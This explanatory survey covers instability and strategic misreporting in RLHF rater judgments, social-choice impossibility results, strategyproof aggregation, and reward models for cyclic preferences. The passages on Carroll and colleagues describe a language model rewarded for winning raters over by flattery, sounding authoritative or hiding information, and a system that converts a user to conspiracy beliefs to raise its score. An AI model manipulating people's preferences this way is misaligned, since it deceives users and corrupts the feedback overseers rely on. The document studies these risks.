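Repeating questions within a session measures error and wavering. If raters' answers differ more between sessions than within them, this suggests that their preferences have changed, provided that they answer honestly and don't just repeat answers they remember from earlier in the session.

The direction of the changed answers also helps distinguish random error from a lasting change in taste. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical device in research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. They gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of the repeats. One of them moved three examples into the category "annoying" and four out of it, which looks like random error, because a lasting change in taste would have moved most of them the same way.

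Few data sets allow these checks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that widely used RLHF data sets lack the repeated items or dates needed to measure stability. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe dates as often available but find rater codes less reliable. If a data set has dates but no rater codes, a shift in the judgments could mean that people changed their minds or that different people joined.

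### How stable people's answers are

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

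On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. This measure pools repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, so it does not separate wavering from a lasting change in preferences. Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The analysis leaves out about 1,000 of the original 1,410 participants, who may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

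People's preferences may be less stable when they judge AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Independent errors at a rate of 20% would produce that figure even if no preferences changed, and the rate would be lower if some of the changed answers were ties. People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

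*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how much language models' responses resemble one another, found more stable ratings. Its annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

Some unstable answers do not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts do not show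 how common either kind is. Still, treating every changed answer as a new ranking risks recording preferences that people do not have.

### Four reasons for a change

Raters may come to rely on fewer criteria because they are tired or because they have learned which criteria matter. Many participants in the kidney study used fewer features in later sessions, which either fatigue or learning could explain. Testing raters again after a rest could separate the two, since fatigue should fade and learning should last. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) tests for learning by comparing each annotator's labels on the same texts before and after the main task.

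Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of identical labels, a sign of inattention. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The longest delays came in the later batches, near exams and deadlines, so the delay itself may not have caused the lower agreement. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that some of the students conferred, although they were supposed to work independently.

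Changes of this kind do not always average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. A reward model would then learn the average over the raters' states of mind, however many judgments the developer collected. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data yet.

**Revised guidelines.** A developer might first tell raters to reward brevity and later tell them to put accuracy first. The raters' judgments can then change even if their own preferences don't. Lambert describes typical contracts for human data in which the goals and methods narrow during the early batches, and the developer throws away much of that work. A change in guidelines is the easiest kind of change to detect because it affects all raters on a known date. Recording the guideline version with each judgment prevents judgments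 made under different guidelines from forming a spurious cycle.

Someone who liked the brief response to the mole question may really change their mind after a doctor finds a melanoma. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments made on the spot can mislead when the consequences of advice appear only later, and recommends asking people again. A real change of mind should last, and the rater should be able to give a reason for it.

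The responses a rater compares can change what the rater wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that raters in RLHF judge a response after reading it, so training can reward a language model for winning them over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Detecting it therefore requires comparing the rater with similar people who did not use the system, so one rater's judgments are not enough.

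### Giving old comparisons less weight

A developer can give recent judgments more weight if they are a better guide to what people want now. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) do this in *Right Now, Wrong Then* for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairwise judgments without a separate reward model. They multiply the penalty for each judgment by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and k is the judgment's age in time steps. With γ = 0.95, a judgment loses half its weight about every 13.5 steps.

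The right discount γ depends on how much preferences change. Son and colleagues assume a known limit B on the total distance the model's ideal parameters move over the whole period, whether in one jump or many small changes. For a simplified model with d parameters and T time steps, they set γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). With eight parameters, 100 time steps and a limit of 2, γ is 0.95.

*ANACONDA* (2022), which studies learning from comparisons as preferences shift, explains that no method can keep up in the worst case if preferences can change without limit. Even when the change is limited, learning requires more comparisons. In the analysis by Son and colleagues, halving the guaranteed error takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many in standard results for fixed preferences.

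Son and colleagues tested the method on artificial drift. In one experiment, the preferred answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from Americans' answers to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. In other experiments, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The advantage reached 20 percentage points when most preferences reversed shortly before the end. Without drift, the method did as well as ordinary DPO. But in some of the tests, they set the discount using the true date of the change, which a developer would not normally know.

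Discounting also weakens judgments that are still valid. Suppose A over B and B over C are old and count half as much as the recent judgment C over A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put C above A by 0.84, with B halfway between them. The resulting ranking, CBA, contradicts both older judgments. If the rater's current ranking is CAB, they still prefer A to B, but the scores put B above A. Discounting the two older judgments equally by any amount gives the same order.

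*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that tries to forget only what has gone out of date. The system chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user, then learns from the user's rating. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the system becomes less certain about the features of that response and explores them again, but keeps its confidence in everything else. For example, a user who starts to prefer longer answers may still care about accuracy.

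In tests based on 1,500 people's ratings, with simulated changes of preference, this method beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. It beat by 4 points the rule of always choosing the response with the highest predicted rating, and did about as well as that rule when preferences were stable.

A system can do well in such tests without having learned a person's real preferences. *PREFER* (2026), which adapts review summaries to each user, proves a bound on its prediction losses that depends on how much the user's preferences change. It notes that the bound does not show how closely its estimates track those preferences.

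### Which of a person's rankings should count

Methods that favour recent judgments assume that the latest preferences are the ones to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues question this with the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The table shows the eight objectives they compare.

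| Preferences to satisfy | Argument in favour | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The person at that moment lives with the result | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The final ones | People judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections to being influenced count for nothing |
| The initial ones | Changing people's minds should bring no reward | The person may be unable to outgrow them |
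| Those the person would have developed without the AI | People can still grow | The AI cannot help them do better than that, and influence may still pay |
| Those held at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | This rules out influence | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only those about the immediate result | The AI has no reason to plan for future preferences | Some influence pays at once, as clickbait does |
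| One set chosen as correct | Some preferences are better founded than others | Somebody has to choose them |
| All those the person could come to have, with none worse served than if the AI did nothing | No version of the person loses | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

One of their examples shows how the first three approaches can go wrong. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. A system that adds up his ratings at each moment loses 100 by converting him and gains 100 at every later step, so over a long enough period it scores highest by converting him. If only his final view counts, converting him raises the system's score immediately. Using his initial view protects him unless he already believes the theories. The system would then keep showing them to him even if he later came to reject them.

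Keswani and colleagues think that whether to rely on a person's earlier or later judgments depends on why their preferences changed. The earlier judgments are the better guide if the person is using fewer criteria because they are tired, but the later ones are better if the person has worked out what matters to them. Since choices alone rarely reveal the cause, Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

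Combining a person's successive rankings by vote can bring back the cycle, as it does for the rater who rotates through ABC, BCA and CAB. The last objective in the table avoids the cycle by requiring unanimity. If a rater has moved from ABC to CAB and the system would otherwise show B, it can show A instead, because both rankings place A above B. But for the rater with the rotating ranking, every replacement is worse in at least one ranking, so the system must keep whichever response it started with.

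## Raters who misreport on purpose

Raters who know how a developer will use their judgments may submit a ranking that differs from their real preferences. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rank the three responses to the mole question, and majority votes on each pair determine which response the system gives.

| Rater | True ranking | Submitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | ABC | ABC |
| Ben | BAC | BCA |
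| Cara | CAB | CAB |
| Majority | ABC | none: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

If all three are honest, A beats both B and C by two votes to one. Ben cannot make B win, because Ann and Cara both prefer A to B. But if he moves A to the bottom of his ranking, C beats A, and A no longer wins outright.

Whether lying helps Ben depends on how the developer resolves the cycle and how much he likes A. Suppose B is worth 1 to him, C is worth 0, and A is worth u, between 0 and 1. If the developer picks one of the three at random, Ben's expected value is (1 + u)/3 if he lies and u if he is honest, so lying helps him when u is below one half. The lie raises his expected value from 0.2 to 0.4 when u is 0.2, and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 when u is 0.8. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the three responses equal scores, so training would no longer favour A. If the developer resolves cycles by a fixed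 priority order, Ben gains when B comes first, loses when C does, and gets the same result as if he were honest when A does.

Ben also needs to know the other raters' rankings. If Ann's ranking were ACB instead of ABC, his false ranking would make C, his least favourite, beat both A and B.

The cycle here arises only from strategic misreporting. The only three rankings that represent it are ABC, BCA and CAB, so an analyst who fits three rankings recovers BCA, which nobody holds, and misses Ben's real ranking. Misreporting can also hide a real cycle. If three people truly hold ABC, BCA and CAB, the one who holds ABC can submit BAC, and B then beats both A and C. This benefits that person if they would rather have B for certain than a random choice among the three.

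### What the impossibility theorems cover

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that few voting rules are strategyproof. Their theorem covers rules that accept every possible ranking from each voter and always select one winner without using chance. If at least three items can win under such a rule and there is no dictator (a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins), then in some situation a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

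Gibbard's own theorem is broader and covers any procedure in which each person chooses from a finite set of actions and the actions together determine one outcome. Suppose at least three outcomes are possible, and no single person can force whichever outcome they choose regardless of what others do. Then someone can have preferences for which the best action depends on what others do. Because the actions need not be rankings, the theorem also applies when raters submit pairwise judgments, with or without cycles.

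With only two possible outcomes, majority vote is strategyproof, since voting against one's favourite can never help it win. In 1978 Gibbard extended the analysis to rules that use chance, showing that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a lottery over rules that each either depend on one person's report or allow only two outcomes. One example is to draw a rater at random and choose that rater's favourite. This rule would remove Ben's reason to lie, but A would win only a third of the time, even though it beats both other responses when everyone is honest.

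### When the outcome is a trained model

Most of these conditions still hold when the outcome is a trained model. Far more than three models are possible, usually no single rater controls the result, and Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows for chance. The doubtful condition is that people could have any preferences at all over the outcomes. If everyone judges a model by a weighted sum of the same features, such as accuracy and kindness, many preferences cannot occur, and more rules may be strategyproof.

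In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues study this case for a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses, and prove that a separate vote on each choice is strategyproof. Suppose the model faces each of the three pairs from the mole question equally often and follows the majority each time. If Ben is honest, he gets A, B and A, worth (1 + 2u)/3 on average. His lie only replaces one A with C, which lowers the average to (1 + u)/3. The lie helped him earlier because the three votes together had to produce one winner.

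Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus. A rater's menu is the set of outcomes they can obtain given the other raters' reports, and a strategyproof rule always gives the rater their favourite outcome from that menu. In the original vote, Ben's menu consists of A, C and the cycle. If he would rather have the random choice that follows the cycle than A, he does not get his favourite by reporting honestly.

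More surprisingly, they prove that ordinary RLHF on pooled judgments is strategyproof if raters make no errors and the model faces the same mix of pairs in training and in use. On average, the model then affects people as if it followed a randomly chosen rater on each pair. If raters sometimes waver, they can gain by exaggerating, for example by always picking a response they would honestly pick only 60% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pooled training can also reward misreporting because it can amount to ranking responses by their average win rate, a rule known as the Borda count. A language model that writes its own answers chooses among far more than two responses, so the guarantee for pairs does not rule out Ben's lie.

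Choosing a rater at random can also greatly reduce welfare. In the earlier example, 82% of people score A higher than B by 1, and 18% score B higher by 10. Following a random rater selects A 82% of the time, although B has the higher average score, so people would be better off on average with a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best achievable welfare. In their tests on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and chatbot responses, the loss was limited because minorities with strong preferences rarely opposed majorities with weak ones.

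### Limiting each rater's influence with a median

Raters can gain by exaggerating when a method estimates how much each rater values a response and adds up the results. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two features, which we can think of as accuracy and kindness. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about kindness. A balanced response scores 1/2 on both features, while a blunt one scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on kindness.

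When raters report honestly, the balanced response has a total of 1 and the blunt one 3/4, so the method chooses the balanced response. If the rater who cares about accuracy pretends to dislike kindness as much as they like accuracy, the balanced response's total falls to 1/2 and the method chooses the blunt one. That rater's own reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

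A rater can do much more harm by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody values, when their preferred response is the only one that has it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one such rater can reduce the average reward almost to zero. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the worst-off group instead of the average, can also be manipulated.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method can earn an average reward as low as 1/k of the best possible when there are k raters, even with unlimited data. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth 0.99. Every other response is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice gives an average of 0.99, but choosing any one rater's favourite gives about 0.1. Gibbard's 1978 theorem shows that the only other strategyproof option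 is to vote between two responses fixed in advance. If there are many responses, those two are unlikely to include the shared second choice.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate from each rater's judgments how much weight they give to every feature.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For every feature, take the median of the raters' weights, allowing for all the values in those ranges.
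4. Choose the model whose reward is highest under the least favourable of the resulting medians.

Taking the median limits how far a rater can shift the result by exaggerating. If three raters give kindness weights of 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1. If the first rater instead reports −100, the median is still 1, but the average falls from 0.67 to about −33.

The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour without affecting the others. The choice between more and less of each feature is then a separate vote, and votes between two outcomes are strategyproof. Real responses often involve trade-offs. For example, more accuracy meant less kindness in the choice between the balanced and blunt responses. The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

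Estimation errors still allow some manipulation. With d features and n judgments per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving that gain takes about four times as many judgments. The comparisons must also cover every model that a lie could produce, whereas standard guarantees only require good coverage of the best model.

The reduction in average reward is at most proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n), again ignoring logarithms and differences in coverage. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and the second from estimation errors. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many judgments to keep the second term constant.

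The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the average as raters are added, and lopsided opinions can prevent this. For example, if 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −2, the average is −0.2 but the median is 1. The method then trains the model towards a feature that lowers the average reward, however many raters take part. This happens because the method ignores the strength of preferences, both for raters who exaggerate and for honest raters who feel strongly.

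### Charging for influence

Payments can discourage lying without changing which model the developer trains. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that share a fine-tuned model, such as departments of a company. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. The developer maximizes the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

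Without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting. For example, a group that gives its least favourite response a reward above zero can gain by reporting a lower value. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group for the loss it imposes on the others. The charge is how well the others would have done if the provider had trained the model without that group, minus how well they do with the actual model.

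One can apply this charge to the two raters above, leaving out the penalty. If the rater who cares about accuracy is honest, the method chooses the balanced response, as it would without that rater, so the charge is zero and the rater keeps a reward of 1/2. If the rater lies, the other rater's reward falls from 1/2 to 0, so the charge is 1/2 and the liar keeps 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, which is less than the 1/2 from honesty.

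Under this scheme, honesty is best for each group whatever the others report, and no honest group ends up worse off than with no reward and no charge. If the reward models contain errors of up to ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. The payments don't make the model less accurate, because the provider still maximizes the same total. Calculating exact charges for n groups requires n additional training runs. Reusing models saved during the main run avoids these runs, but honesty is then no longer guaranteed to be best. The payments also work only for objectives that add up the groups' rewards, which excludes MaxMin-RLHF.

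Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one valuing harmless responses and the other humorous ones. In a second test, the competing values were the quality of summaries and their faithfulness. A group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its disagreement with the other group when there were no payments, but honesty did best in every case tested once payments were added. The tests covered only these two simple forms of lying, and the scheme chose from a limited set of blended models.

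Charging works well for customers who commission a model together. It works less well for ordinary raters, because developers pay them for their work and they would be unlikely to pay to take part.

### Raters who want money or less work

Paid raters may not care how the model behaves. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who saves effort by tossing a coin on some pairs. Such a rater isn't trying to steer the model, so measures against careless work are more suitable than taking a median.

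The usual safeguard is to have an expert check some of the answers. Because honest people disagree about close pairs, a mismatch with the expert is weak evidence of carelessness. On three of the four data sets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal checker would need 100 to 500 judgments per rater to reach a reasonably reliable verdict.

They recommend repeating pairs and comparing the rater's two answers instead. A rater with stable preferences who always takes care gives the same answer every time, while one who tosses a coin on 20% of pairs gives the same answer on 90%. A developer can then pay raters for consistency. If pay rises steadily with measured consistency, its gap from the ideal contract shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of repeated pairs. With a single bonus for passing a threshold, the gap shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√(n log n).

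Another way to detect careless work is to mix in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends questions that have nearly certain answers and the same format as the rest. Raters who can recognize the test questions may answer only those carefully. If the answer is a matter of taste, the test rewards raters for guessing what the developer prefers.

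Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers workers who report how likely it is that a road is congested, before sensor data show whether it is. Workers may exaggerate to gain influence or pay, as weather forecasters sometimes overstate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan give more weight to workers whose past reports were accurate, and prove that honesty is then a worker's best strategy.

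Compared with relying on the most accurate worker, the platform's extra loss over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T, so the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the platform uses a median instead, the extra loss can grow in proportion to T, because a median never gives full weight to the best-informed worker. The method needs a later fact to check each judgment against, such as whether a mole was cancerous, and no such fact would show which response was kindest.

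*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a way to pay raters without a reference answer. Suppose one rater compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. The first rater earns two units if the three answers form a ranking with C in the middle, loses two if they form a cycle, and otherwise gets nothing. If most people agree on one ranking, a rater who prefers A to B should expect others to prefer C to B more often than they prefer C to A. Honest answers then earn the most on average, provided the other raters are honest too. In a test on 249 people's rankings of sushi, more than 75% earned a positive amount with their real answers, compared with about half with random ones.

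The scheme requires raters to have similar views and win rates to follow a common order, so it can penalize honest answers where a real majority cycle exists. Suppose equal numbers of people hold ABC, BCA and CAB. An ABC rater who honestly picks A over B completes a cycle with probability 4/9 and the ranking ACB with probability 1/9. The expected payment is −2/3 of a unit, while picking B would earn +2/3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that polarized preferences can make lying profitable. They also exclude raters who want to distort the result, since influence over a model could be worth more to them than the payment.

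### What a consistency filter removes

Developers can discard raters whose answers contain a cycle or who change their answer when a pair is repeated. The table gives the chance that each check flags different kinds of rater. The cycle check uses one judgment on each of the three mole pairs, and the repeat check uses one repeated pair.

| Rater | Flagged for a cycle | Flagged for a changed answer |
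|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every time | 25% | 50% |
| Holds one ranking, with 10% errors | 9% | 18% |
| Honestly goes by two criteria out of three, and so prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the longer response to save effort | 0% | 0% |
| Falsely answers as if holding BCA | 0% | 0% |

Both checks catch more careless raters when each rater answers more questions. With five responses, for example, random answers to all ten pairs contain a cycle 88% of the time. But more questions do not help catch someone like Ben, who can answer all of them from the same false ranking. A rater could also imitate another person's natural wavering, as strategic raters do in the model by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

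Filtering can therefore increase strategists' influence. If five of 100 raters are strategists and a filter removes 20 of the others, the strategists' share of the judgments rises from 5% to 6.25%. A filter for cycles also removes evidence that some raters really have circular preferences, so an analyst may wrongly conclude that every rater has a consistent ranking.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can change what a model learns even when nobody misreports on purpose. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points. They found that inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, whereas removing purely random noise should not have shifted the average much. We cannot tell from the change alone whether the remaining raters were more accurate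 or held different views.

Checking repeated pairs is the safer filter, because it doesn't exclude honest people who give the same circular answers each time. Neither check can expose Ben, since an honest person whose true ranking was BCA would give the same answers.

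## Reward models that allow for several rankings

A reward model that gives each response a single score reduces the cycle on the mole question to a three-way tie. Developers can keep more of the cycle by giving each response several scores, comparing responses two at a time, or representing each response as a vector. Using several scores can preserve the separate rankings, while the other two designs keep only the win rates.

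### Several scores for each response

A developer who knows which criteria or groups underlie the judgments can train a reward model for each. Suppose three reward models each follow a different one of Condorcet's rankings, scoring the first response 2, the second 1 and the third 0.

| Reward model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Kindness | 1 | 0 | 2 |
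| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the scores with equal weights brings back the tie. If accuracy counts for half and the other two criteria for a quarter each, the averages are 1.25, 1 and 0.75, which gives the ranking ABC. A weighted average, like a sum of points for each criterion, can never produce a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* makes this objection to reward systems that score several qualities. Letting the weights vary from prompt to prompt does not change this, because all responses to the same prompt still share one set of weights.

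A majority vote among the three reward models reproduces the cycle. The share of reward models that favour one response over another can serve as its win rate, which here is two thirds at each step. A few dozen equally weighted reward models can approximately match the win rates of any mixture of rankings, by the sampling argument of Halpern and colleagues. But a vote that ends in a cycle does not pick a response, so the developer needs a further rule.

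Max–min training, used in MaxMin-RLHF, sets how often the language model writes each response so that the worst-off group gets the highest possible average score. If the three reward models stand for three groups, always writing A gives the brevity group an average of zero. Each response's three scores add up to 3, so the groups' averages do too, and the worst-off group can average at most 1. The language model reaches this maximum only by writing each response a third of the time.

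Max–min training ignores group size, so a group with 1% of the population counts as much as one with 98%. It also requires comparing scores between groups, which pairwise judgments do not support. Adding 5 to all the accuracy group's scores does not change its predicted choices, but that group can then never be the worst off. Max–min training would then write B a third of the time, C two thirds of the time, and A never. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero point as well as estimate the groups from linked judgments.

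### Training a model that no rival beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents the method as a standard two-step recipe. The developer first fits the preference model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, as in Bradley–Terry training. The developer then looks for a policy (a set of probabilities for writing each response) that no other policy beats more than half the time. Two copies of such a policy form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by switching to another policy.

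On the mole question, suppose a rival writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, and each response beats the next two thirds of the time. If identical responses count as half a win, then

- always writing A wins with probability 1/2 + (b − c)/6;
- always writing B wins with probability 1/2 + (c − a)/6;
- always writing C wins with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/6.

The rival avoids losing to any of these only if b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, so all three must be equal. The only equilibrium is therefore to write each response a third of the time.

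The answer changes when the majorities differ in size. In the earlier population, 40% of people hold ABC, 35% hold BCA and 25% hold CAB. The table compares what several methods favour. Methods that need scores from each group use 2, 1 and 0.

| Method | Favoured response or policy |
|---|---|
| Average of the groups' scores, weighted by size | B |
| Bradley–Terry model of the pooled judgments | B |
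| Kemeny's method | A |
| Max–min training | A, B and C a third of the time each |
| Nash learning | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

A policy trained with Nash learning produces B least often, although a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. In a cycle of three responses, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. The margin between C and A is the smallest, so B gets the lowest probability.

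Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, Nash learning mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others, and that it then mixes at least three. It can still leave some responses out. With the fourth response, D, and equally strong preferences on every pair, the equilibrium remains a third each for A, B and C, because D would beat this policy only 44% of the time.

Small changes in the population have little effect on the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups. Each group has a firm preference on only one pair of responses, and together these preferences form a cycle. With group shares of 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8%, the equilibrium gives the three responses almost equal probabilities. A fully optimized Bradley–Terry policy produces one response every time, and switches to a different one if the first group becomes slightly larger than the others.

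### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single model can find the equilibrium by playing against itself, instead of training two competing models. This works because the two sides of the game have the same options and opposite interests. In the paper's method, self-play preference optimization, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets a reward equal to the share of the others it beats.

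Self-play can follow the cycle without converging. If the model writes A too often, C wins more than half of its comparisons, so training makes C more common. B then becomes more common because it beats C, and A becomes more common again because it beats B. The policy averaged over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may keep circling it. Storing many past versions of a large language model to average them takes a lot of memory.

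Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, which compares the model's responses with those of a blend of the current and original models. Its latest policy approaches the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes moving away from the original model. A standard measure of the policy's distance from that equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds.

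The penalty can change the equilibrium substantially. Suppose the original model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. The equilibrium on the mole question is then about 47% A, 17% B and 35% C, instead of a third each. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that another algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without a penalty, provided that some equilibrium uses every response. The mole question meets this condition with three responses, but not when D is added with equally strong preferences.

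Evidence that these methods improve on ordinary RLHF is limited. Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on continuous control tasks, with circular preferences made by combining several simulated groups. Self-play consistently found the equilibrium, while the reward-model method always ended up with a single behaviour. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Against an RLHF baseline, the best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of the time, but plain self-play won only 48.9%. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair, because the two approaches relied on different learned models, and say they did not intend to show that either is better.

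### Responses as vectors

A preference model that takes two responses together as input needs a separate calculation for every pair, or 4,950 for 100 responses. Its output can also depend on which response comes first. The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by turning each response into a vector (a list of numbers) and comparing the vectors with a fixed formula.

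In two dimensions, if A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the formula is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

A positive s means that A is preferred, and A's win rate is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The formula is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two win rates add up to one. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

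s is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees can represent A, B and C. The angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120 degrees. Each value of s is therefore sin 120°, or 0.87, so each response beats the next 70% of the time. Shortening the vectors to 0.89 reduces the win rates to two thirds.

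Those 70% win rates already violate the triangle inequality, and longer vectors bring them as close to 100% as desired. The general preference model can therefore represent judgments that no mixture of rankings could produce, so a good fit does not show that the data came from consistent rankers.

The number of dimensions also differs from the number of rankings. In two dimensions, each response beats those within the next half-turn around the circle and loses to the rest. If there are no ties, three rankings are always enough to reproduce the directions of such preferences, by Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's result on circular patterns. But three rankings can also reproduce some preferences that two dimensions cannot.

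For example, suppose a response W beats A, B and C, which still form a cycle. The rankings WABC, WBCA and WCAB reproduce this pattern. Two-dimensional vectors cannot, because the responses W beats must all lie within one half-turn, and vectors that form a cycle cannot. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that the pattern needs four dimensions (the model adds dimensions in pairs). Adding W therefore doubles the number of vector dimensions from two to four but leaves the majority dimension at three.

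Vectors are a far more compact way to match exact win rates. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that ten dimensions are enough to match any win rates on ten items, as long as none is exactly 0 or 100%. A mixture of rankings can match only some of these win rates, and it can need 46 rankings to do so.

Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on artificial cycles. They built the cycles from a data set that rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, using a different quality to decide each comparison in a cycle. The model predicted every preference correctly in all four tests. A Bradley–Terry model got 50% to 63% right, and no model that gives each response a single score could get more than two thirds right. The results show that the general preference model can learn cycles using its vectors, but not that cycles are common in people's judgments.

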